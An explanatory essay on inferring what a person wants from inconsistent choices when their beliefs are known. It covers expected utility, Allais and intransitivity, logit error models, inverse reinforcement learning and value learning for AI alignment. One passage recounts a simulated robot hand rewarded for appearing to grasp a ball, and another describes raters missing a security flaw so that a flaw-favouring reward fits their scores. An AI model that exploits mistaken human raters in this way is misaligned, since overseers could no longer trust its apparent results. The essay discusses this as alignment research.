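# Inferring a utility function from the inconsistent decisions of a human whose beliefs are known

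## What is given, and what is to be found?

Utility inference means working out what a person wants, and how much, from what they do. Economists study it under names such as choice modelling and preference elicitation. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a program might watch someone drive and infer the goals that would make that driving sensible. Most of these methods assume that the person chooses consistently, apart from some noise. People often don't, and the question is whether an observer can still infer what they want.

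In one version of the problem, the observer knows the person's beliefs and how the person would choose in every situation, including situations that will never arise, and has to find only what the person wants. Knowing the beliefs helps because an observer who sees only choices has to guess at both beliefs and wants. Someone who takes an apple over a banana may like apples better, or may think the banana is made of wax (the example comes from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory).

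### The formal problem

Let w stand for a state of the world: rain, for instance, or no rain. A belief p attaches a probability p(w) to each state. The person also perceives a situation s, which settles what actions are open. For each belief and perceived situation the person has a decision distribution, meaning a probability of taking each available action. The decision rule h collects all of these distributions:

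h(p, s) = the probability of each available action, for someone who believes p and perceives s.

Machine learning researchers call h a policy. It is like an enormous table with a row for every combination of belief and situation, and it contains no information about how the person arrives at a choice. Assuming that we have the whole table is a strong assumption, because real people face only a tiny fraction of the choices in it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sees little hope of finding anyone's utilities from their actual choices alone.

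The unknown is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. An outcome is what follows from taking a particular action in a particular state of the world. Utility here measures how much the person wants the outcome, for any reason (duty, hunger, love, terror), rather than how much pleasure or welfare it brings. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person in an abusive relationship who does degrading things because she badly wants to please her partner. Her acts may serve her wants very well even though they damage her interests.

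### Expected utility

Beliefs and utilities combine in a simple way. The expected utility of an action x is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(x) = Σ p(w) · u(x, w), summed over all states w.

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this number is highest, but doesn't have to calculate it. The principle specifies which actions a person with these beliefs and wants should take, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the person can arrive at them by habit or instinct just as well as by arithmetic.

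John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which people fit this description. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any option that yields various prizes with known probabilities. It has five conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
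- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another such gamble is worse.
- Independence: someone who likes A at least as much as B also likes "A with probability q, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability q, otherwise C", whatever C is.
- Reduction: only the overall probabilities of the prizes matter, however many stages the lottery has.

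There is a utility function whose expected values rank lotteries as a person does if and only if the person's preferences satisfy all five. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A utility of 5 therefore means nothing on its own, but we can meaningfully say that the step from A to B is three times the step from B to C.

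A person who maximises expected utility gains nothing by choosing at random. Suppose someone takes action x with probability q and action y the rest of the time. Their expected utility is q · EU(x) + (1 − q) · EU(y), a weighted average of the expected utilities of the two actions. If those differ, the average is smaller than the larger one, so the person would do better by taking the better action every time. Mixing does no harm only when the two actions tie, and a small shift in belief will usually break a tie. In a consistent person's decision rule, then, nearly every probability is 0 or 1, and a rule with many intermediate probabilities departs from expected utility maximisation.

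A utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every choice a tie, so it fits any behaviour. *Utility extraction*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, warns that methods that assume consistency can extract only trivial utility functions like this from real decisions, because those decisions are often inconsistent. To exclude such functions, we can call a decision rule inconsistent when no expected-utility maximiser with the given beliefs and some preference among the outcomes at stake would follow it.

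### The umbrella

In an invented example that has all the parts of the problem, a person decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. An observer knows how likely she thinks rain is, and how often she takes the umbrella at each level of belief.

| Her probability of rain | How often she takes the umbrella |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 88% |

Let a be what she gains by having the umbrella when it rains, and b what it costs her to carry it around when it stays dry. Both are differences between utilities. If she thinks rain has probability p, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by

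p · a − (1 − p) · b.

Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, a and b mean nothing separately. An observer would like to know their ratio, a:b. A ratio of 3:1 would mean that staying dry in a downpour matters to her three times as much as not carrying unneeded weight on a fine day.

If a and b are both positive, a person who maximises expected utility could not produce this table. The expression above rises with p and equals zero at exactly one value. A consistent person would leave the umbrella at home whenever p is below that value and take it whenever p is above, and she could mix the two only at the value itself. The woman in the table mixes them at three different values of p. For her to be indifferent at even two of these, a and b would both have to be zero, and then she would not care about getting wet or about carrying the umbrella.

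Her behaviour still makes some sense. She takes the umbrella more often as rain becomes more likely, and at even odds she takes it more often than not. To infer from the middle row that a is larger than b, we have to assume something that isn't in the table, namely that she takes the better action more often than the worse one.

### Four ways to be inconsistent

The umbrella table shows random variation, in which a person with the same belief in the same situation acts differently on different days. One explanation is that the person's attention wanders. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a forum essay, summarises a psychological model by Busemeyer and Townsend in which the payoffs stay fixed but the weight a person puts on each possible event changes from one occasion to the next. In two of the essay's gambles, A pays 200 if the first event happens and loses 200 if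 the second does, while B loses 500 on the first event and pays 500 on the second. If the first event has probability 0.6, A is worth 40 on average and B is worth −100, so a maximiser always takes A. But someone who dwells on the second event enough to give it more than half the weight will take B that day.

However, choices can be inconsistent without being random. A person can make the same choices every time, so that every probability in the table is 0 or 1, without there being a utility function that fits those choices.

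Intransitive choice is the clearest case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go to the mountains, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains he picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. No utilities can satisfy u(home) > u(Rome) > u(mountains) > u(home). *Descriptive Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such cycles. He used five gambles, running in even steps from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. On his reading of the data, a significant number of people preferred each gamble to the next, which had a visibly smaller prize and seemed about as likely to win, yet preferred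 the last gamble to the first, which was clearly less likely to win. Others replicated the results, but researchers still dispute how much support there is for intransitive preference.

Violations of the independence axiom have a more famous example. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, one between options 1 and 2 and the other between options 3 and 4:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
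|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people take option 1 over option 2, since a certain million is hard to give up, and then take option 4 over option 3. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring option 1 to option 2 means that u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0). Subtract 0.89·u(1) from each side and what remains is

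0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring option 4 to option 3 means that 0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0). Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from each side gives the earlier inequality reversed, so no utilities fit both choices. In effect, options 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of a million, and options 3 and 4 share an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, the shared part should make no difference. The pattern is common. In a 1974 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Slovic and Tversky found it in 17 of 29 subjects.

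The last of the four is reversal over time. Early in the evening, a man would rather have one drink than none or two. After the first drink, he would rather have a second. He has learned nothing new about alcohol or tomorrow morning, so his beliefs about the consequences can be the same at both times. His decision rule can include both choices because having had a drink is part of the situation he perceives. But no single utility function over the number of drinks can rank one above two and also two above one.

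How many of these cases count as inconsistent depends on how finely the observer describes the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and then refuses £1 to swap it for the blue. If the only outcomes are mugs and money, no utility function fits her choices. If "giving up a mug that is already mine" also counts as an outcome, they are consistent. Maurice's choices become consistent in the same way if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. The observer can make any fixed pattern of choice consistent by including the action itself in the outcome and assigning 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Such a function contains no information beyond the behaviour it came from.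 The observer therefore has to list the outcomes first, and drawing up that list requires assumptions about what the person might care about. In Emily's case, the observer has to decide whether her reluctance to part with her mug reflects what she wants or gets in the way of it.

Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage had this disagreement, though they agreed about what people had chosen. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais got Savage to express preferences that violate expected utility theory, for which Savage published his own axioms two years later. After thinking it over, Savage decided that his preferences had been a mistake, comparable to holding contradictory beliefs. Allais thought that when evidently sensible people have such preferences, that is a reason to think that rationality does not require independence.

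### Why anyone wants the answer

Anyone who has a person's decision rule h can predict their decisions without knowing their utility function. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), a machine learning paper, distinguishes between descriptive and normative models, using terms from economics. A descriptive model captures behaviour as it is, as a program trained to copy someone does, while a normative model specifies the best behaviour according to some utility function.

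The second kind becomes interesting when somebody wants to help the person do better than she does by herself. It therefore matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of open problems in the field, includes the question of how to construe a utility function from what humans "want". It adds that humans do not seem to have coherent utility functions, and that economists and computer scientists had extracted utility functions only over narrow ranges of preference, such as those a particular decision-support system needs. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the reason for going further. An AI system that imitates people can at best match their performance, but one that knew what they care about could pursue it more capably than they can.

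Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stripped the task down to what he called the easy goal inference problem. Imagine unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. These terms are very generous, since data and computation are free and a rough answer will do. Christiano considered the problem wide open all the same, and thought it would stay very tough even for a simple toy universe with simple decisions in it. (The problem with known beliefs is more generous still, because his table lists only observations and actions.)

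His argument depends on what counts as a good model. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one. Here accuracy is not enough, because a perfectly accurate model of a human only mimics that human. In the umbrella case, a flawless copy of the woman would leave the umbrella at home on 27% of the mornings when rain is as likely as not, just as she does. To serve her better, a helper has to decide which part of her behaviour is a mistake and avoid copying it. If she forgets the umbrella on those mornings, the helper should hand it to her every time. If she takes it on the other 73% out of a nervous habit she would gladly lose, the helper should leave it in the hall.

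Choosing between those two accounts means choosing an error model, a description of how a person's decisions depart from those that would be best given her beliefs and utilities. The error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought", determines which of her behaviour the helper keeps as evidence and which it discards as error, so it largely determines what the helper will take her to want.

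In narrow domains, a crude model of human error is enough. People driving to a destination behave roughly rationally, and it is about right to assume that they make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. Christiano doubted that this would carry over to designing a city, running a company or setting policy, which have wide-ranging consequences. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, but reproductive success is not the utility function anyone wants to find. He expected that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, and he suspected that cognitive scientists might one day conclude that the question was never well defined.

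More data doesn't help in the usual way either. A learning algorithm works by improving a model's score, which is usually how well the model fits what people do. The forgetful woman and the nervous woman take their umbrellas on exactly the same mornings, so both explanations get the same score.

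## What could be recovered if the person were consistent?

If the woman with the umbrella never made mistakes, an observer would not need to choose an error model. Her actions would always be the best ones given her beliefs and wants, so the observer would only need to find utilities that make them best. Even then, the observer could not learn everything about her wants.

### The switching point

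Suppose she leaves the umbrella at home whenever she thinks the chance of rain is below 0.3, and takes it whenever she thinks the chance is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3 the two actions must be equally good, so

0.3 · a − 0.7 · b = 0,

and a:b = 7:3. Having the umbrella in the rain is worth a little over twice what it costs her to carry it on a dry day. If she switches at some other belief p*, the same step gives p* · a = (1 − p*) · b, or

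a : b = (1 − p*) : p*.

Someone who switches at even odds has a ratio of 1:1, and someone who takes the umbrella once the chance of rain reaches 10% has a ratio of 9:1. An observer with only a few rows of the table can only narrow the ratio to a range. If the person leaves the umbrella when her belief in rain is 0.1 and takes it when her belief is 0.5, the ratio is between 1:1 and 9:1.

Switching points can yield a whole utility function. We can set the utility of the best outcome, A, to 1 and that of the worst, C, to 0. For any outcome B in between, the person chooses between B for certain and a gamble that pays A with probability q and otherwise C. At the value of q where they switch to the gamble, the two options are equally good to them, so u(B) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q. For example, if someone gives up a certain $1 million for a gamble between $5 million and nothing only when the chance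 of the $5 million exceeds 0.9, their utility is 1 for $5 million, 0.9 for $1 million and 0 for nothing.

Suppose another function v fits the same choices. At the switching point it must satisfy v(B) = q · v(A) + (1 − q) · v(C), and since q = u(B), this rearranges to

v(B) = v(C) + [v(A) − v(C)] · u(B).

So v differs from u only in its unit and zero point, as follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. If the person faces every such gamble, everything about their utilities is identified except the unit and zero point, which are arbitrary.

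### How many decisions it takes

Nobody has the complete table. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how many decisions an observer needs to see when a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which will turn out to be correct. Its running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

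There are four possible losses, one for each combination of treating or not and heart attack or not. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, apart from unit and zero point, only one number, c, matters. It is the extra loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from missing a heart attack. The doctor's best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. In the umbrella case, c is b/(a + b), which is the switching point p*.

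The observer calculates the probability of a heart attack for each patient, looks at whom the doctor treated, and picks any value of c that fits. The estimate will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions reaches

log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε),

where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are ten times rarer, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

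When the right decision is always obvious, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so we learn nothing from that decision about how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. The decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more informative. The useful cases are those near the person's own threshold, and uncertainty alone isn't enough. If a doctor's threshold c is 0.3 and every patient has a probability of either 0.05 or 0.6, every case is uncertain, but the observer learns only that c lies between those two numbers.

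The method requires the observer and the doctor to share the same correct probabilities, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an observer rarely has these in practice. They also allow for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of the rest. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, the formula for the number of decisions stays the same, with p_c measured on the doctor's cruder scale. If the observer doesn't know, their bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. If the observer assumes only that the doctor is close to optimal, even unlimited data would not determine c.

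### Odd tastes and false beliefs

We can rewrite the condition for taking the umbrella as

[p / (1 − p)] · (a / b) > 1.

Her choice depends only on the product of the odds she gives to rain and her ratio of utilities. Suppose she starts taking the umbrella when the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain. If she trusts the forecast, her ratio is 1:1. If she thinks forecasters exaggerate, and treats "50%" as 30%, her ratio is 7:3. An observer can't tell which ratio is right without knowing her beliefs.

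The same confusion can be much more serious. A man who starves beside a full plate may want to die, or he may want to live and believe that the food is poisoned. Watching him refuse the plate again tomorrow won't show which is true. An observer who thinks he just has unusual preferences would let him starve, but one who knew his belief would taste the food in front of him to show him it is safe.

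Savage hoped to get both beliefs and utilities out of choices among bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it doesn't, Savage would conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. That works if £10 is worth the same to her either way, but it may not be. A football fan may refuse a generous bet against her own team because she is sure it will win, or because the money would be no comfort if it lost.

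Her utilities would then be state-dependent, meaning that a prize's value to her varies with the state of the world in which she gets it. We can multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide every utility in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This changes every product p(w) · u(x, w) by the same factor, so all her choices stay the same. A person could satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still value every prize twice as much in the rain. His theorem yields a single set of probabilities only because it uses utilities that don't vary with the state, and no bet can show that hers don't vary.

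When we know the person's beliefs, we can no longer shift value between probability and utility in this way, but a smaller ambiguity remains. If we add 100 to the woman's utilities for both actions on rainy days, the difference between them, a, stays the same, and so does everything she does with her umbrella. We therefore can't infer from her umbrella choices whether she likes or dislikes rain. For that we would need a choice that affects how much rain she gets, such as where to go on holiday.

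### Feedback on what someone thinks they saw

Known beliefs also help when the evidence is people's judgments rather than their actions. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their behavior, and raters can be wrong about what a system did. In one early case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. An observer who ignores this mistaken belief will conclude that they wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

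In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré proposed treating a rater's approval as a judgment of what she believed had happened. If we know she thought the robot hand was holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she wants the robot to grasp the ball, and we can train it to do that.

Their model treats an event as a list of features, each present to some degree. The rater's score is the sum of how strongly she believes each feature to be present multiplied by how much she likes it. Each score gives one linear equation in the unknown likings. In one of their examples a child called Alice scores four stories:

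| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story made of these features.

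A person's likings are ambiguous when we can change them without changing any of her scores. Lang and Forré describe someone who rates samples of computer code and misses the only security flaw in them. Her scores don't depend on how she feels about flaws, so a reward function that favors flaws fits them perfectly. Adding a sample with a flaw that she notices removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the first flaw. More generally, there is no ambiguity if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she believed she saw.

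This theoretical result rests on strong assumptions. Raters must be able to put an exact number on what they think they saw, and the observer must have the right list of features and know how strongly the rater believes in each. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about, but they show that a richer model works as well if it can represent everything the true model can and has no ambiguity of its own.

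### When the wants are known and the beliefs are not

The reverse problem shows how much the beliefs contribute. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer can predict an agent whose utility is known but whose beliefs about cause and effect (its world model) are not. They were concerned with AI systems, and assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

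In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose the patients then start taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything seen so far exactly. In the first, B would now help 80% of patients and A only 20%. In the second, A would help 80% and B 40%. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing B, while an AI with the second would switch to A, and an observer could not tell from any record of past behaviour which model the AI has.

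They calculate that the advantage of B over A, in the AI's view, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Watching the agent in several environments narrows such ranges. If the agent learns only that part of the environment has changed, not how, the observer can't rule anything out.

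Inferring what a person wants therefore requires knowing what she thinks each action would lead to, both under present conditions and in situations that have never come up.

### Choices that lead to further choices

So far each decision has stood alone. In a sequential problem, an action brings an immediate reward and also affects which state the person will be in next. Her reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A consistent person maximises the expected value of

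r(s₀, a₀) + β · r(s₁, a₁) + β² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the future. With β = 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a decision rule, or a record of someone's actions, and searches for a reward function that the person could have been maximising. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for a decision rule that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it together with a field in which economists had been solving almost the same equations since the 1980s. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110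 million trips on Google Maps to estimate which routes travellers like, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Even with unlimited data about a perfectly consistent person, though, many reward functions fit. Take a woman who is each day either in the city or at her cottage, and who can stay where she is or drive to the other place. Let β be 0.9, and compare two reward functions:

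| Where she is | What she does | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | Stays | 1 | 0 |
| Cottage | Drives to the city | −1 | −11 |
| City | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| City | Drives to the cottage | −1 | 8 |

With the first function, she likes days at the cottage and dislikes driving. Staying at the cottage forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If she is in the city, driving to the cottage at once is worth −1 + 0.9 · 10 = 8, and waiting a day before driving is worth 0.9 · 8 = 7.2. So she drives to the cottage and stays there.

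With the second function, she gets no utility from being at the cottage, but she enjoys setting out for it and hates leaving. Driving there at once is still worth 8, and putting it off is still worth 7.2. With both functions, if she is already at the cottage, a trip to the city and back is worth 3.8 less than staying there, and all her choices are the same.

The second function comes from the first by potential shaping. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

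r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what she thinks it might be. In the table, h is 10 for the cottage and 0 for the city. When we add up the discounted rewards over time, the amount added for entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on acting from it, and only −h(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the state she started in. Since she can't choose where she started, every plan open to her has gained or lost the same amount.

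A logit chooser is someone whose odds of taking one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value. For fixed β and fixed beliefs about what actions lead to, two reward functions give a logit chooser the same decision rule if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives this theorem, which goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The result is plausible because the table has four rewards, but the decision rule has only two free numbers, the probability of staying in each place. The two missing numbers are the values of h.

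A perfect maximiser reveals less than that, because her choices show which action is best but not by how much. She would behave the same way if a day at the cottage were worth 1.5 instead of 1.

### Patience and new environments

The discount factor is hard to infer too. Suppose the woman has β = 0 and so doesn't care about tomorrow. With the second reward function she would still drive to the cottage and stay there. An observer can't tell whether she is a patient person who likes the cottage or an impatient one who likes setting out for it. Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial reward function, the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action, fits any logit chooser perfectly. It fits whatever β is, because it makes the future equally valuable from every state. Researchers therefore usually assume a value for β, although restrictions on the rewards can sometimes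 identify it.

Economists often settle the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. In a study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, since the cost of a new engine was known. Kang calls this a normalisation, like choosing a zero point, that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong and the predictions may be too.

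The cottage example shows why the warning matters. An observer might reasonably guess that staying put is worth nothing in either place. If the first reward function is the true one, that guess produces exactly the second, which does no harm as long as nothing changes. But suppose a flood closes the road, so that anyone who sets out from the city has to turn back and ends the day there. Under the first function, she loses 1 on each attempt and gains nothing, so she stays in the city. Under the second, each attempt is worth 8, so a helper who relied on it would send her down the flooded road every morning.

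Seeing her in a changed environment is also the remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. An observer who has the full decision rule, with a row for every belief, has many such environments to compare. Suppose the woman sometimes thinks she might get through the flood, with probability q each day. Reaching the cottage is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 to her and trying lowers her utility by 1, so she sets out whenever q is above 1/9. An observer who knows β and sets the value of an idle day in the city to zero can work out from that switching point that she values a day at the cottage as much as she dislikes the drive.

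In 2016 the computer scientists Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished experimental from representational ambiguity. Ambiguity is experimental if it would disappear once the observer could watch the person in other environments. For example, watching the person when the road floods would rule out the second reward function. Representational ambiguity, such as the choice of unit, would remain in every environment.

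The kind that potential shaping belongs to depends on which variables the observer allows in the reward function. In the table, the woman gets her 8 for setting out. Suppose she instead gets it for arriving, and gets −1 when an attempt ends back in the city. This function implies the same choices as the first one, both on the flooded road and in any other environment we could put her in. Her choices could never show whether she values being at the cottage or values getting there and dreads leaving, but a helper with the wrong function would still make all the right decisions for her.

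## Can the inconsistency be treated as random error?

The woman in the umbrella table has no clean switching point. The oldest way to model people like her is to assume that she has a single utility function and makes random errors when she acts on it. The psychologists Louis Thurstone (1927) and Duncan Luce (1959) built some of the first such models, and models derived from theirs are still the standard error models in economics and machine learning.

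### From noise to log-odds

Suppose that she doesn't perceive the expected utility of an action exactly. For each action x she perceives EU(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a random error that is different every time, and she takes the action that looks best. With two actions, x and y, she takes x when

EU(x) + ε(x) > EU(y) + ε(y),

or, rearranging, when

ε(y) − ε(x) < EU(x) − EU(y).

How often this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow the normal bell curve, we get the probit model. Researchers more often assume a slightly lopsided curve, the type I extreme value distribution, because the difference between two such errors follows a simple formula. The probability that she takes x is then

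P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · [EU(x) − EU(y)])).

This is logit choice. The number λ is her precision, which is higher when her errors are smaller. If λ is 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as λ grows she gets closer to always taking the better action. Dividing P(x) by the probability of y, which is 1 − P(x), gives the odds, e^(λ · [EU(x) − EU(y)]). Taking the logarithm leaves

log-odds of x over y = λ · [EU(x) − EU(y)].

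An observer who knows how often she takes each action can therefore calculate the differences in expected utility between them. She makes a mistake less often when it would lose her more expected utility. With λ = 1, she takes the better of two actions 73% of the time if its expected utility is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2 and 95% if it is higher by 3.

### Solving the umbrella table

Taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by p · a − (1 − p) · b, so for a logit chooser

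log-odds of taking it = λ(a + b) · p − λb.

If we plot this against her belief p, we get a straight line. It has the value −λb when she is sure of a dry day and λa when she is sure of rain, so any two points on the line are enough to find a:b. Her actual log-odds are:

| Her probability of rain | How often she takes the umbrella | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | about −1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | about 1 |
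| 0.9 | 88% | about 2 |

These points aren't on a line, because the log-odds rise by 2 over the first step and by only 1 over the second. The observer in this problem knows the exact choice probabilities, so the difference can't be due to chance, as it could be with a short record. The human is therefore not a logit chooser with one fixed utility function and one fixed precision.

An observer who wants an answer anyway has to decide where the misfit lies. Suppose the first two rows are right. The line through them has slope 5 and meets p = 0 at −1.5 and p = 1 at 3.5, so a:b is 3.5:1.5, or 7:3. The other pairs give very different answers:

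| Rows fitted | λa | λb | a:b | What the line implies for the remaining row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7:3 | 95% at 0.9, instead of 88% |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 9:1 | 50% at 0.1, instead of 27% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.375 | 1.375 | 19:11 | 62% at 0.5, instead of 73% |

Least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared misfit, gives about 2.1:1. This attributes some of the error to each of the three rows, which is also an assumption about her errors. Staying dry in a downpour could matter to her nine times as much as not carrying the umbrella on a dry day, or less than twice as much, depending on which of her decisions we call the mistake.

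### How noisy she is, or how much she cares

The log-odds give us only λ multiplied by a difference in utility, so if we double all her utilities and halve λ, every probability stays the same. For one person with one level of noise, this isn't a problem, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and λ cancels out of the ratio a:b.

It matters when we compare people. Two other women might both have a ratio of 7:3, the first with log-odds of −1, 1 and 3 in the three rows and the second with −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. We couldn't tell from their umbrella choices whether the second cares half as much about the outcomes, or cares just as much but is more distracted in the mornings.

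The same problem arises within one person if her noise varies with the situation. Suppose the precision λ differs between rows of the original table, and a:b is 3:1. Taking the umbrella is then worth −0.6, 1 and 2.6 more than leaving it, in units of b. Precisions of about 1.7, 1 and 0.8 reproduce all three log-odds exactly. Suitable precisions also exist for every other ratio between 1:1 and 9:1. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) states that if precision can depend on the options in any way, the logit model implies only that people choose the better of two options at least half the time, and never with complete certainty.

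### Errors, hidden reasons and changing tastes

Economists often treat the term ε(x) not as an error but as a real part of what the person wants that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust explain that this is how their field reconciles random-looking behaviour with the theory that people maximise utility. The person always takes the best action, but she knows things about her circumstances that the observer doesn't. For example, the woman may have a heavy bag to carry on some mornings. The formula and the probabilities are the same as before, but she has made no mistakes, and a helper who pressed the umbrella on her every time would be a nuisance. In principle the bag belongs in the perceived situation s, with its own rows in the table, but other hidden factors, such as a passing mood, are harder to list.

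We could also suppose that her utility function itself changes. Each morning she has a new a and a new b, both positive, and acts on them perfectly. Then she takes the umbrella whenever her belief in rain is above that day's switching point, b/(a + b), and the table shows how her switching points are spread out:

| Switching point | That day's a:b | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | more than 9:1 | 27% |
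| 0.1 to 0.5 | between 1:1 and 9:1 | 46% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | between 1:9 and 1:1 | 15% |
| Above 0.9 | less than 1:9 | 12% |

This model fits the table exactly, as it would fit any table in which she takes the umbrella more often as rain becomes more likely. On mornings with a 50% chance of rain, the noise model implies that she makes a mistake 27% of the time by leaving the umbrella, while this model implies that she is always right.

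Economists call this random expected utility. In *Random Expected Utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer worked out which patterns of choice among lotteries it can produce. For example, adding an option never makes another more likely to be chosen, and people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on offer. The pattern must also satisfy a version of the independence axiom, so mixing every option with the same lottery doesn't change how often each is chosen.

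Where the model holds, the choice frequencies determine the whole distribution of utility functions. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for money prizes. Suppose someone chooses between a lottery and a copy in which a little probability has moved from some prizes to others. She keeps the original if the move lowers expected utility, and the change in expected utility is a weighted sum of the prizes' utilities. By varying the move and recording how often she keeps the original, we learn the distribution of every such sum. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, this determines the joint distribution of the utilities.

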